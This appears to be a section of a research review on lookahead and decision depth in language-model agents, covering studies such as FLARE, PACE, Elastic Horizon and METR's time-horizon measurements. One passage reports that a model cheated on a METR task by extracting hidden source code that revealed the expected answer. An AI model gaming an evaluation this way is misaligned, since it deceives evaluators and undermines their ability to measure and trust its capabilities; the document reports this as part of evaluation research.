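Each task in BRIDGE always starts in the same state, so BRIDGE cannot be used to measure how common it is for tasks to have a new puzzle in each episode. Procgen normally generates new mazes at random, but every Maze task in BRIDGE is a single fixed level, so an agent can solve it by memorizing a route.

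## Controlled tests of lookahead in language-model agents

Most of the agents discussed so far began training with a random or nearly random policy. Reinforcement learning on a language model begins with a pretrained model, which already writes fluent text and often picks sensible actions, so the relevant H is the one calculated with that model as the exploration policy. Laidlaw and colleagues calculated H this way for pretrained policies in video games, but nobody seems to have published an estimate for a language model.

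### The pretrained model as exploration policy

Such an estimate would be hard to compare with the values in BRIDGE. If every token counts as an action, a model chooses among roughly 100,000 actions at each step, and GORP would have to try them all. The number of actions also sets the scale of H. Multiplying the number of rollouts by 1,000 raises H by about 5 in a game with four actions, but by only 0.6 with 100,000 tokens. The scale changes again if an action is a whole message or a tool call.

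The nearest substitute is the coverage coefficient of Foster and colleagues, which is high when the pretrained model rarely gives good responses. They note that common training methods, which sample from the current model without seeking new kinds of answers, can need about as many graded answers as this coefficient. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) argues that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for post-training to succeed, that ordinary next-token training improves coverage, and that its guarantees for coverage avoid a dependence on text length that affects the usual measure of training error.

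In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested how a model's initial probability of producing the rewarded output affects learning. They trained models to produce a fourteen-word film quote and rewarded only the complete quote. Qwen2-7B, which produced the quote in about 3.5 percent of attempts before training, made no progress for 40 training steps and then learned it. Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5 percent and never learned it. The two models differ in size and generation, so these runs do not locate a threshold. The paper provides better evidence by varying the initial probability in a single model. Models trained beforehand to produce the quote learned quickly, while those trained to avoid it failed completely.

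With this reward, producing the quote is a combination-lock problem. Clay and colleagues also tried a reward that rises as fewer letters need changing to turn the output into the quote. They report that models can learn behaviour they almost never produce at the start with this kind of reward. The quote is the same length in both cases, so the difference comes from the reward, as it did in the ten-step example with partial credit.

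Clay and colleagues point out that a conversation of several turns can involve more than 10,000 token choices, whereas the best-known successes of reinforcement learning in games involved 250 to 3,000 actions. Training on such long sequences is possible largely because the pretrained model rarely has to find the right token by chance.

### Carrying out a plan that someone else has made

An agent can fail at a long task because it chose a bad plan or because it made a mistake while following a good one. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) separated the two causes by giving models the plan. Each model received a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In every turn, it was given one word, looked up the number and added it to a running total. The words served as the plan, and the dictionary contained all the necessary knowledge.

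Lookahead doesn't help in this task because the correct total never depends on later words. If each correct total earns a point, k and W are both 1 regardless of the number of turns, so a model that fails after 50 turns isn't failing because it can't plan.

If a model gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the run, it has an even chance of completing ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps. That is 69 steps at 99 percent accuracy and 693 at 99.9 percent, so a small improvement in accuracy can make runs ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues tested seven Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first step, but even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no mistakes fell below half within 15 turns. Its accuracy fell as the run went on, though a constant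 accuracy of about 95.5 percent would produce the same result.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns that the model could see. With a completely correct record, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so the length of the text caused part of the drop. The drop was smaller for larger models, and models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect. But when the record contained more wrong answers, even the largest models made more mistakes at turn 100. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They think it happens because models learn in pretraining to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of errors is likely to continue with more errors.

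Qwen3 models that reason in writing before they answer did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Hiding all but the most recent turns also helped models that do not reason in writing. This works here because the model needs only the last total, but it would fail in a task where early details matter later.

Sinha and colleagues also gave models many words at once and measured how many they could add up in a single turn with at least 80 percent accuracy. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 (670 billion parameters) and Kimi K2 (about a trillion) could not handle more than six. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro handled 120, Claude Sonnet 4 432 and GPT-5 2,176. These models date from 2025, so the numbers are not current limits. The results show that a model can need a lot of computation before it acts even when it has no alternatives to compare, so long written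 reasoning is not in itself a sign of search.

Self-conditioning may also occur in more realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three tests of agents and looked for runs in which the agent repeated or built on its own mistakes. They found this pattern in roughly 20 percent of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33 percent on WebShop (online shopping) and 48 percent on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based simulation). They acknowledge that judging individual steps in these tasks is subjective. Some of the failures they counted also involve poor plans, so the percentages do not isolate problems of execution from problems of planning.

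### Adding lookahead to an agent

The opposite experiment leaves the planning to the agent but gives it a way to look ahead. If the agent does better with lookahead, the task has some depth, at least for an agent that chooses actions as this one did without it. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran this experiment in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* and also proved that lookahead is sometimes necessary.

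Their proof concerns an agent that scores every available action and takes the one with the highest score. Suppose it has two actions, a and b, and scores a higher. Neither earns an immediate reward. The only action available after b earns a reward of M, while the only one available after a earns nothing. The agent takes a and ends up with zero, however large M is. An agent that simulates one further step finds the reward and takes b.

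Beam search, which keeps the B paths with the highest total scores so far, does not solve the problem. If B + 1 worthless actions score higher than b, the search drops b before reaching the reward.

The proof chooses the environment after the score is fixed, so it rules out only scores that fail to reflect an action's consequences. An agent that scores actions by the optimal Q-function also takes the highest-scoring action at each step, and it plays perfectly. Wang and colleagues assume that step-by-step reasoning in language models scores actions short-sightedly, but a model can work through an action's consequences in its written reasoning, or may have learned to favour actions with good consequences.

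The example is also easy by the measure k. Only one action is available after b, so a random player that takes b always collects M, and k is 1. W is 2, because an agent that ignores everything beyond its search must count two rewards, which Wang and colleagues call one step of lookahead. They also prove that an agent that searches d steps and ignores the rest can miss ⌊(T − 1)/(d + 1)⌋ rewards of the largest possible size, or 19 rewards for a 100-step task and a four-step search. This case is easy by k too, because each reward lies just beyond the search and random play after the correct first action would still collect it. The proofs therefore show the danger of ignoring the distant future. An agent can avoid that danger without a deep search if it has a reasonable way to judge what comes later.

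In the main experiments, an agent answered questions by moving through a knowledge graph, a network of facts in which each link connects two things, such as a film and its director. Every graph contained a path to the right answer. Wang and colleagues compared four ways of choosing the next link, using LLaMA 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o, each in two existing agent programs. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers on three sets of questions.

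| Method | CWQ | WebQSP | GrailQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score for the next step | 59.8 | 78.2 | 76.5 |
| Beam search with eight paths | 63.3 | 81.8 | 79.0 |
| Two-step lookahead | 66.5 | 84.7 | 81.6 |
| FLARE | 71.8 | 89.9 | 87.8 |

FLARE, Wang and colleagues' method, simulates 16 paths of up to three steps before every move. A language model compares and rates the paths, and FLARE uses the ratings to revise its estimate of how good each first step is. It then takes one step and searches again. On CWQ, in one of the two agent programs, the smallest model with FLARE scored 58.1 percent, about the same as GPT-4o choosing by the next step alone (58.2 percent).

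Most of the difference between the methods seems to arise at the first move. Wang and colleagues constructed traps, first steps that score well but lead nowhere useful. The agent without lookahead took the trap 56 percent of the time, beam search 72 percent, two-step lookahead 24 percent and FLARE 18 percent. The methods performed equally well when forced to begin with a correct step, and all of them failed when forced into the trap.

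This is good evidence that the questions have some depth for these agents. It does not show how depth grows with task length, because the tasks are very short. WebQSP questions usually take one or two steps and CWQ questions two to four, so a three-step search often covers the whole episode. The further gain from FLARE is also hard to attribute to depth, since FLARE simulates more paths than two-step lookahead and evaluates them differently.

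On ALFWorld, a longer test made up of household tasks, the standard ReAct agent completed 61.3 percent of tasks with GPT-4o mini, and adding FLARE raised this to 77.8 percent. An agent that reasons in writing and was trained with reinforcement learning completed 77.4 percent without an external search. Wang and colleagues credit that agent with partial lookahead. It probably used a different base model, so the comparison is loose, but the result suggests that training can replace much of what explicit search adds.

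Newer models need even less help. In *PACE*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested several 2026 models on ALFWorld with no added search and no training for the task. At a low setting for reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Terra completed 91.4 percent of the tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 94.8 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 97.9 percent. The scores are not exactly comparable with FLARE's, because Li and colleagues left out one of the six task types, which was very difficult for their own model. But the gain from FLARE seems to reflect a weakness of GPT-4o mini more than a need for external search in household tasks. The success rates don't show whether the newer models look ahead in their reasoning or choose the right actions without doing so.

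### How many actions to take before looking again

Li and colleagues mainly studied how long an agent should act before it checks the result. Their system, PACE, adds two small components to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that handles text and images. One proposes the next eight actions, and the other decides whether to carry out the first one, two, four or all eight before looking again. Each look uses one of a fixed number of decisions, and the episode ends when none are left. Both components learn through reinforcement learning, although the first starts by imitating solutions.

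Li and colleagues compared PACE with the same trained network carrying out a fixed number of actions each time. They tried every number from one to eight and kept the best. Besides ALFWorld, they used a sliding-tile puzzle, Sokoban (in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares) and ScienceWorld (simulated science experiments in text).

| Task | Decisions allowed | Best fixed number of actions | Success with it | Success with PACE |
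|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding puzzle | 15 | 3 | 45.3% | 60.9% |
| Sokoban | 6 | 8 | 32.8% | 35.9% |
| ALFWorld, unfamiliar rooms | 9 | 7 or 8 | 38.5% | 48.7% |
| ScienceWorld, medium | 9 | 5 or 7 | 58.2% | 69.1% |
| ScienceWorld, long | 18 | 8 | 44.3% | 57.4% |

The budget partly explains why agents do well with a large fixed number of moves per look. An agent that looks after every move in Sokoban gets only six moves in total. GPT-5.6 Terra solved 1.6 percent of the puzzles this way and 43.8 percent with eight moves per look. The experiment therefore cannot show that frequent looking is bad in itself.

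PACE's choices suggest that the need to observe the environment before acting again varies a great deal within a task. In the medium ScienceWorld tasks, it carried out all eight actions in 83 percent of its decisions, yet it succeeded 20 percentage points more often than the same network did when it always carried out eight. In both puzzles, it carried out more actions per decision when close to the solution than when far from it.

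None of this measures lookahead depth. An agent can carry out eight actions from habit without comparing alternatives, as the walking robots with fixed rhythms did for whole episodes. It can also search eight steps ahead and carry out only one action, as GORP does.

The failures that Li and colleagues describe have two different causes. In one Sokoban puzzle, the agent followed a fixed sequence of four moves that pushed a box left once too often and trapped it in a corner. This made the puzzle unsolvable, so the remaining five decisions were useless. The agent had mispredicted the effects of its moves, and looking further ahead with the same faulty predictions would not have helped. In a ScienceWorld task, the agent had to test whether an apricot conducts electricity. It planned the wiring, a look at the light bulb and the final answer as one sequence, so it committed to an answer before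 it could see the bulb. More planning would not have helped here either, because the agent needed that observation to answer. GORP makes the same mistake in the room with the coloured light.

Results from the 2026 models also show that a known solution can be much longer than a task requires. The example solutions for the long ScienceWorld tasks have a median length of 57 actions. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 70 percent of these tasks when it was limited to one action per decision, and therefore to at most 18 actions in total.

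The puzzles were much harder for these models than the household tasks. When they chose how many moves to make at a time, GPT-5.6 Terra solved 57.8 percent of the Sokoban puzzles, Gemini 3.1 Pro 20.3 percent and Claude Sonnet 5 6.3 percent. None of the three solved more than 6.3 percent of the sliding puzzles under any rule, while Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, at its highest reasoning setting, solved 53.1 percent with eight moves per look. Sokoban and sliding puzzles plausibly require more search than household tasks, but the low scores are weak evidence for this because the models had to read the board from an image, the budget was tight, and the first three models ran at low reasoning effort.

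An agent that chooses its own lookahead depth would give a more direct measurement. *Imagine-then-Plan* (2026) describes how to train one. The method uses a learned model of the environment to simulate the future from each step of recorded expert behaviour. It then labels each step with a suitable lookahead depth, with a penalty for looking further. The agent learns to predict these depths and then refines its predictions through reinforcement learning, again with a penalty for lookahead. The predicted depths would show where in a task looking ahead helps that agent enough to justify the penalty, although they would also depend on the size of the penalty and the accuracy of the simulation.

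### How many turns to allow

Developers must also decide how many turns an agent may take in each training episode before the episode counts as a failure. In *Elastic Horizon*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with different limits on AppWorld, where an agent operates simulated shopping, payment and email apps. Its success rate, counting the best of eight attempts, rose from about 17 percent with a limit of 10 turns to about 60 percent with 30. Limits between 30 and 60 turns all gave about the same result. On BFCL, a test of calling software functions over several turns, results were similar for limits between 20 and 50. Zhang and colleagues call the point where the limit stops mattering the "effective interaction frontier", or H*. H* counts turns and is unrelated to H.

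Their method adjusts the limit during training. It takes the 90th percentile of the lengths of the last 100 successful runs, adds ten turns to allow for harder tasks, and moves the current limit a tenth of the way toward the result. If the limit is 50 and the 90th percentile is 20 turns, the target is 30 and the next limit is 48. Without the ten extra turns, a limit that starts too low could not rise, because runs that reach the limit count as failures and so no success can be longer than it.

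The next table gives average success rates in percent for Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters.

| Turn limit in training | AppWorld, 7B | AppWorld, 14B | BFCL, 7B | BFCL, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 15 | 21.5 | 56.6 | 66.9 | 68.8 |
| Always 50 | 31.1 | 65.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Rising steadily from 10 to 50 | 36.2 | 67.5 | 69.1 | 70.2 |
| Elastic Horizon | 39.5 | 77.9 | 71.6 | 73.6 |

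A high turn limit can hurt performance as well as waste computation. On BFCL, both models did worse with 50 turns than with 15, and the smaller one's training became unstable. *Long-MDR* (2026), which trains agents to research questions with search tools, offers an explanation. Early in training, an agent that has gone off course mostly uses extra turns to prolong a failed attempt, which teaches it little. *Long-MDR* therefore starts with a small limit and raises it to 75 turns as the agent improves. Like the growing locks in *TorsionNet*, this makes learning easier without changing the finished agent's task.

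The plateau shows how many turns an agent uses when it succeeds, not how many it must consider together. Suppose the task is to check thirty bank accounts one after another and report the total. An agent limited to twenty turns will always fail, because the task takes at least thirty. But the agent doesn't have to consider several turns together, because it can choose each one correctly by opening the next account on the list.

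## Language-model agents: human completion time and decision depth

Turn limits measure a task's length in an agent's own actions, while METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures it by how long the task takes skilled humans. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate. METR's figures have risen from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Agents may have improved because they plan further ahead, but they may also just make fewer mistakes in easy steps.

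Decision depth would distinguish between these explanations. It is the number of future decisions an agent must weigh together to choose its next action well, given how it would continue by default. If the default is random play, decision depth is the smallest sufficient k. A language model's default is whatever it would do without comparing plans.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method:

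1. METR pays skilled people to do each task as quickly as possible and combines the times of those who succeed. It uses the geometric mean, which gives a single very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would.
2. An agent attempts every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.
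4. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 percent, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80 percent.

The curve is logistic in the logarithm of time. If t is the human time, h the 50% horizon and β the steepness of the curve, the predicted chance of success is

1/(1 + (t/h)^β).

Setting the success probability to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β). An agent with h = 8 hours and β = 1 therefore has an 80% horizon of 2 hours and a one-in-three chance of completing a 16-hour task.

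Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) counts 228 tasks in the suite METR used in early 2026. For 29 percent of them, METR had no valid human times and used an expert's estimate. The people METR hires have about five years of relevant experience but don't know the project. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* therefore compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or freelancer.

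Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. They attribute the gains mainly to greater reliability and to improvements in adapting to mistakes, logical reasoning and tool use.

### The figures in 2026

As models improved, METR's estimates became less precise. METR estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the suite has few very long tasks and that the human completion times for those tasks are more often guesses.

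A few tasks can therefore change the result a lot. When METR (2026) left out the publicly available tasks in a March 2026 check of its modelling assumptions, the estimate for Opus 4.6 fell to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all the difference came from a few machine-learning tasks on which this model did especially well. In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

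The time horizon that METR (2026) estimated for GPT-5.6 Sol in June depended heavily on how METR treated attempts in which the model cheated. METR detected more cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent program. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. An agent that finds the answer this way skips the work that took a person hours, including any planning.

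METR's November update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that required judgment. They designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of these useful. Designing an evaluation could have considerable depth, because the value of a design may become clear only after someone has built and used it. But the task also requires knowing what researchers find useful, and the result does not show whether the models failed because of the depth, a lack of this knowledge, or both.

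The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than any single horizon estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons, allowing for uncertainty in human completion times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people's times would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation.

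### What METR says the measure means

In a January note on limitations, METR (2026) describes the 50% time horizon as the amount of serial human labour an agent can replace half the time. An eight-hour horizon therefore does not mean that the agent works alone for eight hours. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR says this is largely because agents take fewer actions, since they often write code in one go and need to look up fewer things.

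The measure also depends on the kind of work. Time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer through its screen than for software tasks, partly because models perceived the screen poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 2 minutes for making coffee in the real world. These differences reflect perception and physical skill at least as much as planning.

Results from ordinary office and research work are often lower too. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) found that, at 80 percent success, horizons extrapolated from METR's were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for employees. Tasks like these can require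 familiarity with an organization and its unwritten preferences, so a low score does not show that a task has great decision depth.

### Two tasks of eight hours

A person's working time includes reading, typing, waiting for programs to run, debugging, looking things up and choosing between plans. Only choosing between plans always involves comparing possible futures, although debugging sometimes does. Two tasks can therefore take a person the same amount of time but differ greatly in decision depth. The following pair of tasks illustrates this with made-up numbers.

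In the first task, a programmer has to update 96 files to work with a new version of a library. Each file takes five minutes. Some files depend on others, so the programmer must update them in a fixed order, which a tool prints out. After updating each file, the programmer runs tests to check that it works.

In the second task, an engineer designs a service that must find any order among a million records within 100 milliseconds. The engineer first decides whether to store the records in one large table or many small ones, then how to index, group and cache them. Any design passes the early tests, which use only a few records. A test in the eighth hour uses all million records and shows how fast the design is.

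| Activity | Updating files (hours) | Designing the service (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Typing | 4 | 3 |
| Waiting for tests | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Debugging | 0.5 | 1 |
| Looking things up | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Choosing between plans | 0 | 0.5 |

The first task has a decision depth of 1 because the best next step is to update the next file on the list correctly, whatever the later files contain.

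Updating the 96 files would count as one long task under METR's rule, because they have to be updated in order. The rule excludes work that is easy to divide, such as updating 96 unrelated files. METR describes solving 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could share the work. A sequence of easy choices can still qualify if it is impossible to divide.

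The depth of the second task depends on the agent's habits. Suppose an agent normally indexes, groups and caches records in ways that suit one large table. Small tables are faster, but only if all three of these later choices suit them. The next table shows the shortest response time, in milliseconds, that the agent can find for each design when it weighs some decisions together and makes the later ones by habit.

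| Decisions weighed together | One large table | Many small tables |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 500 |
| 2 | 300 | 450 |
| 3 | 300 | 400 |
| 4 | 300 | 60 |

With a depth of 3 or less, the agent chooses the large table and misses the 100-millisecond target. It needs a depth of 4 to see that small tables can work, so the task has the same structure as a small deceptive reward. For an engineer who habitually fits the later choices to the tables, the depth is only 1, because continuing by habit already gives 60 milliseconds. The late test alone does not make the task deep, because if small tables were also faster under the agent's usual habits, the agent could compare the two designs by carrying each through to the final test, as GORP does with k = 1.

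### What researchers have measured instead

No published study seems to have measured decision depth in tasks like METR's, but researchers have recorded several other quantities that might serve as proxies.

The number of actions is a poor substitute, since agents often need fewer than the people whose times define the task's length, and the number can vary widely between agents. In the long ScienceWorld tasks, for instance, Claude Sonnet 5 often succeeded with far fewer actions than the example solutions contain. The number of tool calls is also a poor substitute, because an agent may make dozens of calls to look things up before making one that changes anything.

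Tokens measure how much text a model processes. METR stops each run at a token and time limit, then checks whether the agent had enough tokens, because a failure caused by a low limit could look like a lack of ability. But a Vending-Bench run takes millions of tokens even though its decisions are simple, while the design choice above might take a few hundred.

"Messiness" describes how far a task is from a clean, self-contained exercise. Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on messier tasks. METR later found that agents also succeeded much less often when it judged their work as a whole instead of with an automatic test. Messy tasks may include more decisions with delayed consequences. They can also have unclear goals or involve other people, which makes them harder whatever their decision depth.

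The number of dependent steps is closer to what METR tries to measure. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems. Each step depends on the last, but an agent might still do well by fixing whichever problem it sees next. Sinha and colleagues' running-total task is an extreme case, since every answer depends on the previous one and lookahead is useless.

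The time a task takes humans does not always predict whether a model will succeed at it. METR found only a weak relationship between the two in tasks that require understanding videos. OpenAI found no correlation between price and a model's success rate on SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, although a job's price should roughly reflect the hours of work.

Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult each of METR's software tasks was for 26 AI systems and compared this with the time humans took. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time overall, but it was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. An agent whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes may therefore have improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons grow tenfold.

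### A constant chance of failure per minute

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, offers a simple explanation for why success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work. If its 50% horizon is h, its chance of completing a task of length t is

0.5^(t/h).

Doubling the length of a task then squares the agent's chance of success. This chance halves with every additional h of work, so the horizon h is like the half-life of a radioactive substance. Statisticians call this pattern a constant hazard rate.

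The model fits the file-updating task exactly if mistakes are independent and any one of them ruins the result. An agent that updates each file correctly with probability 0.9928 has a 50% chance of finishing all 96, so its 50% horizon is eight hours. It has an 80% chance of finishing 31 files, or about 2 hours 35 minutes of work. Under the model, the 80% horizon is always ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.322, times the 50% horizon. This agent's 99% horizon would be 7 minutes. METR can't check such predictions directly, because measuring 99% horizons would take about 300 highly varied tasks of each length.

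The next table compares this curve with METR's logistic curve, using the same 50% and 80% horizons for both.

| Length of task | Constant hazard | Logistic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 92% | 93% |
| 4 hours | 71% | 70% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 25% | 30% |
| 32 hours | 6% | 16% |

The exponential and logistic curves are nearly identical up to the 50% horizon and separate only for much longer tasks. METR's suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours, so it could not show much of the difference for agents with horizons of many hours. For the earlier agents, Ord judged that the exponential curve fitted about as well as the logistic one, with one adjustable number instead of two. Ord compared the fits by eye and called for a formal statistical test.

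When a task is a chain of easy steps, an agent's horizon can also grow without any increase in decision depth. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 5 percent of the files and never notices, which gives it a 50% horizon of about 68 minutes. If it learns to use the tests to find and repair nine mistakes out of ten, only 0.5 percent of the files end up wrong, and the horizon rises to 11.5 hours. The agent is then ten times as capable by METR's measure, although it still considers one file at a time. Kwa and colleagues include reliability and adapting to mistakes among the main causes of the growth in horizons.

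### Why the curve does not reveal the structure

Ord regards the good fit as indirect evidence that tasks consist of many subtasks and that failing any one of them means failing the whole task. However, quite different tasks can produce the same curve.

Suppose an agent never makes random mistakes but always gets one type of design choice wrong. If each hour of work has an even chance of including such a choice, half of all one-hour tasks include none, as do a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. The agent's success rate therefore halves with each additional hour of task length, exactly as it would for an agent that makes random mistakes and has a half-life of one hour. The difficult choice might have a decision depth of four or more.

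Even a single decision can produce the curve. Suppose an agent must plan its whole route through a maze in advance, guessing between two exits at each junction. If each junction corresponds to one hour of human work, the agent's success rate also halves with every hour.

Repeated attempts can show whether an agent's failures come from random mistakes or fixed obstacles. If an agent has an independent 50 percent chance of success on each attempt at every one-hour task, six attempts will all have the same result in only about 3 percent of tasks. If fixed obstacles decide the outcome, all six will have the same result in every task.

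METR's results are closer to the second case. METR found that GPT-5, which has a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Across all tasks and 26 AI systems, Nguyen and Fithian found that every attempt had the same result in 83% of the sets of repeated attempts. They calculated that this would happen in about 60% of sets if attempts were independent and the chance of success depended only on the system and the human time.

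Ord pointed out that some tasks may be easier per minute than others. This could reconcile a constant hazard within each task with the unanimous results, but the hazard would have to vary a lot from task to task. An agent that completes one two-hour task 95 percent of the time has a half-life of 27 hours on that kind of task. If it completes another two-hour task 5 percent of the time, its half-life there is 28 minutes. A single half-life for the agent would then be a poor guide to its performance on any particular task.

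If an agent fails a task on every attempt, that is not evidence of decision depth either, because the agent may lack a piece of knowledge, misread an image or face a faulty test.

### Evidence from later models

If the hazard is constant, the 80% horizon should always be about a third of the 50% horizon. The first row below gives the figures Ord used. The second comes from *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), which quotes figures METR reported in March 2026. For GPT-5, the LessWrong post *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's original report.

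| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2025 figures | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2026 figures | 55 minutes | 20 minutes | 0.36 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | A little over 1 hour | About 0.1 |

In March 2026, METR corrected a curve-fitting error that had made all the curves slightly too shallow and generally lowered the 80% horizons. The correction probably explains why the ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose. GPT-5's figures predate the correction, so its ratio may also be too low.

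The low ratio for Opus 4.6 remains after the correction, but it depends partly on the logistic curve. The curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few unexpected failures there flatten all of it. When METR changed every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, the model's 50% horizon fell to 9 hours and its 80% horizon rose to over 2 hours. The ratio then exceeded 0.22 but was still below Ord's prediction.

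METR also tried a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard to rise or fall with task length. It predicted results on unfamiliar groups of tasks about as well as the original logistic curve, but a logistic curve with the same steepness for every model did best. In a Weibull curve, a ratio of the 80% to the 50% time horizon below 0.322 corresponds to a falling hazard. However, averaging easy and hard tasks also produces a ratio below 0.322, even if the hazard is constant within each task.

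The flat region that Nguyen and Fithian found is also hard to explain with a single constant hazard. Under that model, an agent with a half-life of 10 minutes should complete 87 percent of 2-minute tasks but only 12.5 percent of 30-minute tasks. If tasks of both lengths are about equally difficult for an agent, extra minutes of human work in this range add little to its risk of failure.

The hazard may also change during a run. In Sinha and colleagues' tests with a supplied plan, it rose for models that did not reason in writing, because earlier errors made later ones more likely. In the data Ord examined, people completed about half of the tasks that take 1.5 hours and more than 20 percent of those that take 12 hours, a slower decline than a constant hazard would predict. People may be better at recovering from mistakes, but Ord notes that mixing people of different ability would also slow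 the decline.

### Measuring decision depth directly

Researchers could measure decision depth directly by adapting GORP's procedure to language-model agents. They would save the state of an agent's computer at several decisions during a task and collect a few plausible next steps from each. They would carry out each step, let the agent continue as usual, and record how often it succeeds. They would then do the same for sequences of two, three and four decisions. The decision depth is the sequence length beyond which searching no longer leads to a better first step.

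The researchers would also have to give shallow and deep searches the same number of attempts. Otherwise a deeper search might do better only because it tries more possibilities, a problem that also makes FLARE's results hard to interpret.

With five options per decision and eight attempts per sequence, this test would take 40 runs from each saved state at a depth of 1 and 5,000 at a depth of 4. By comparison, METR's entire evaluation of a model takes about 1,000 runs. Eight attempts would also be too few to detect small differences, since reliably distinguishing a 60 percent success rate from a 50 percent one takes nearly 400 attempts at each option.

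A smaller experiment would examine only tasks that an agent always fails. Researchers could replace one early decision with an expert's choice and let the agent do everything else. If it then succeeds, that decision was the obstacle. To test whether depth was the obstacle, they could give a second copy of the agent the missing facts but let it make the decision itself, and give a third copy extra time to compare plans but no new facts. In the database example, the third copy should find the small tables if it can predict how fast each combination will be. In the file-updating task, the extra time should make no difference.

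## The argument from short lookahead to little internal search

Even a direct measurement of decision depth would describe only what a task demands of an agent, not what the agent's network computes when it acts. The safety concern about long tasks is about the network's computation. The results on short lookahead suggest an argument that many long tasks give little reason for this concern:

1. Many long tasks have a small k, so an agent can choose well by looking a few steps ahead and judging the rest by random play.
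2. A neural network can learn the values that this lookahead would produce.
3. An agent with those values acts well by taking the action with the highest one.
4. A good policy for these tasks therefore does not need to search when it acts.

Laidlaw and colleagues come close to this argument when they remark that, in BRIDGE, modern algorithms seem to do little more than act greedily on the values of random play. But they study how hard tasks are to learn, so applying their results to the computation inside a trained network is an extrapolation. The objections and replies below are also extrapolations, except those credited to someone.

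### How well the premises hold

The evidence for the first premise comes mostly from short tasks. In BRIDGE, k is 1 in 104 of the 155 tasks, but in only 3 of the 14 tasks outside MiniGrid that last at least 50 steps. The premise would be safer if it referred to "some long tasks" rather than "many".

The premise is also easier to satisfy than it looks. Any task whose only reward is 1 for success has a k of 1, however hard it is. Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle, would be such a task if the only reward were for solving the level. As in the puzzle with 100 switches, finding out which actions have a value above zero can be as hard as solving the level. A small k therefore doesn't determine how much computation it takes to find the values, so the argument depends mainly on the second premise.

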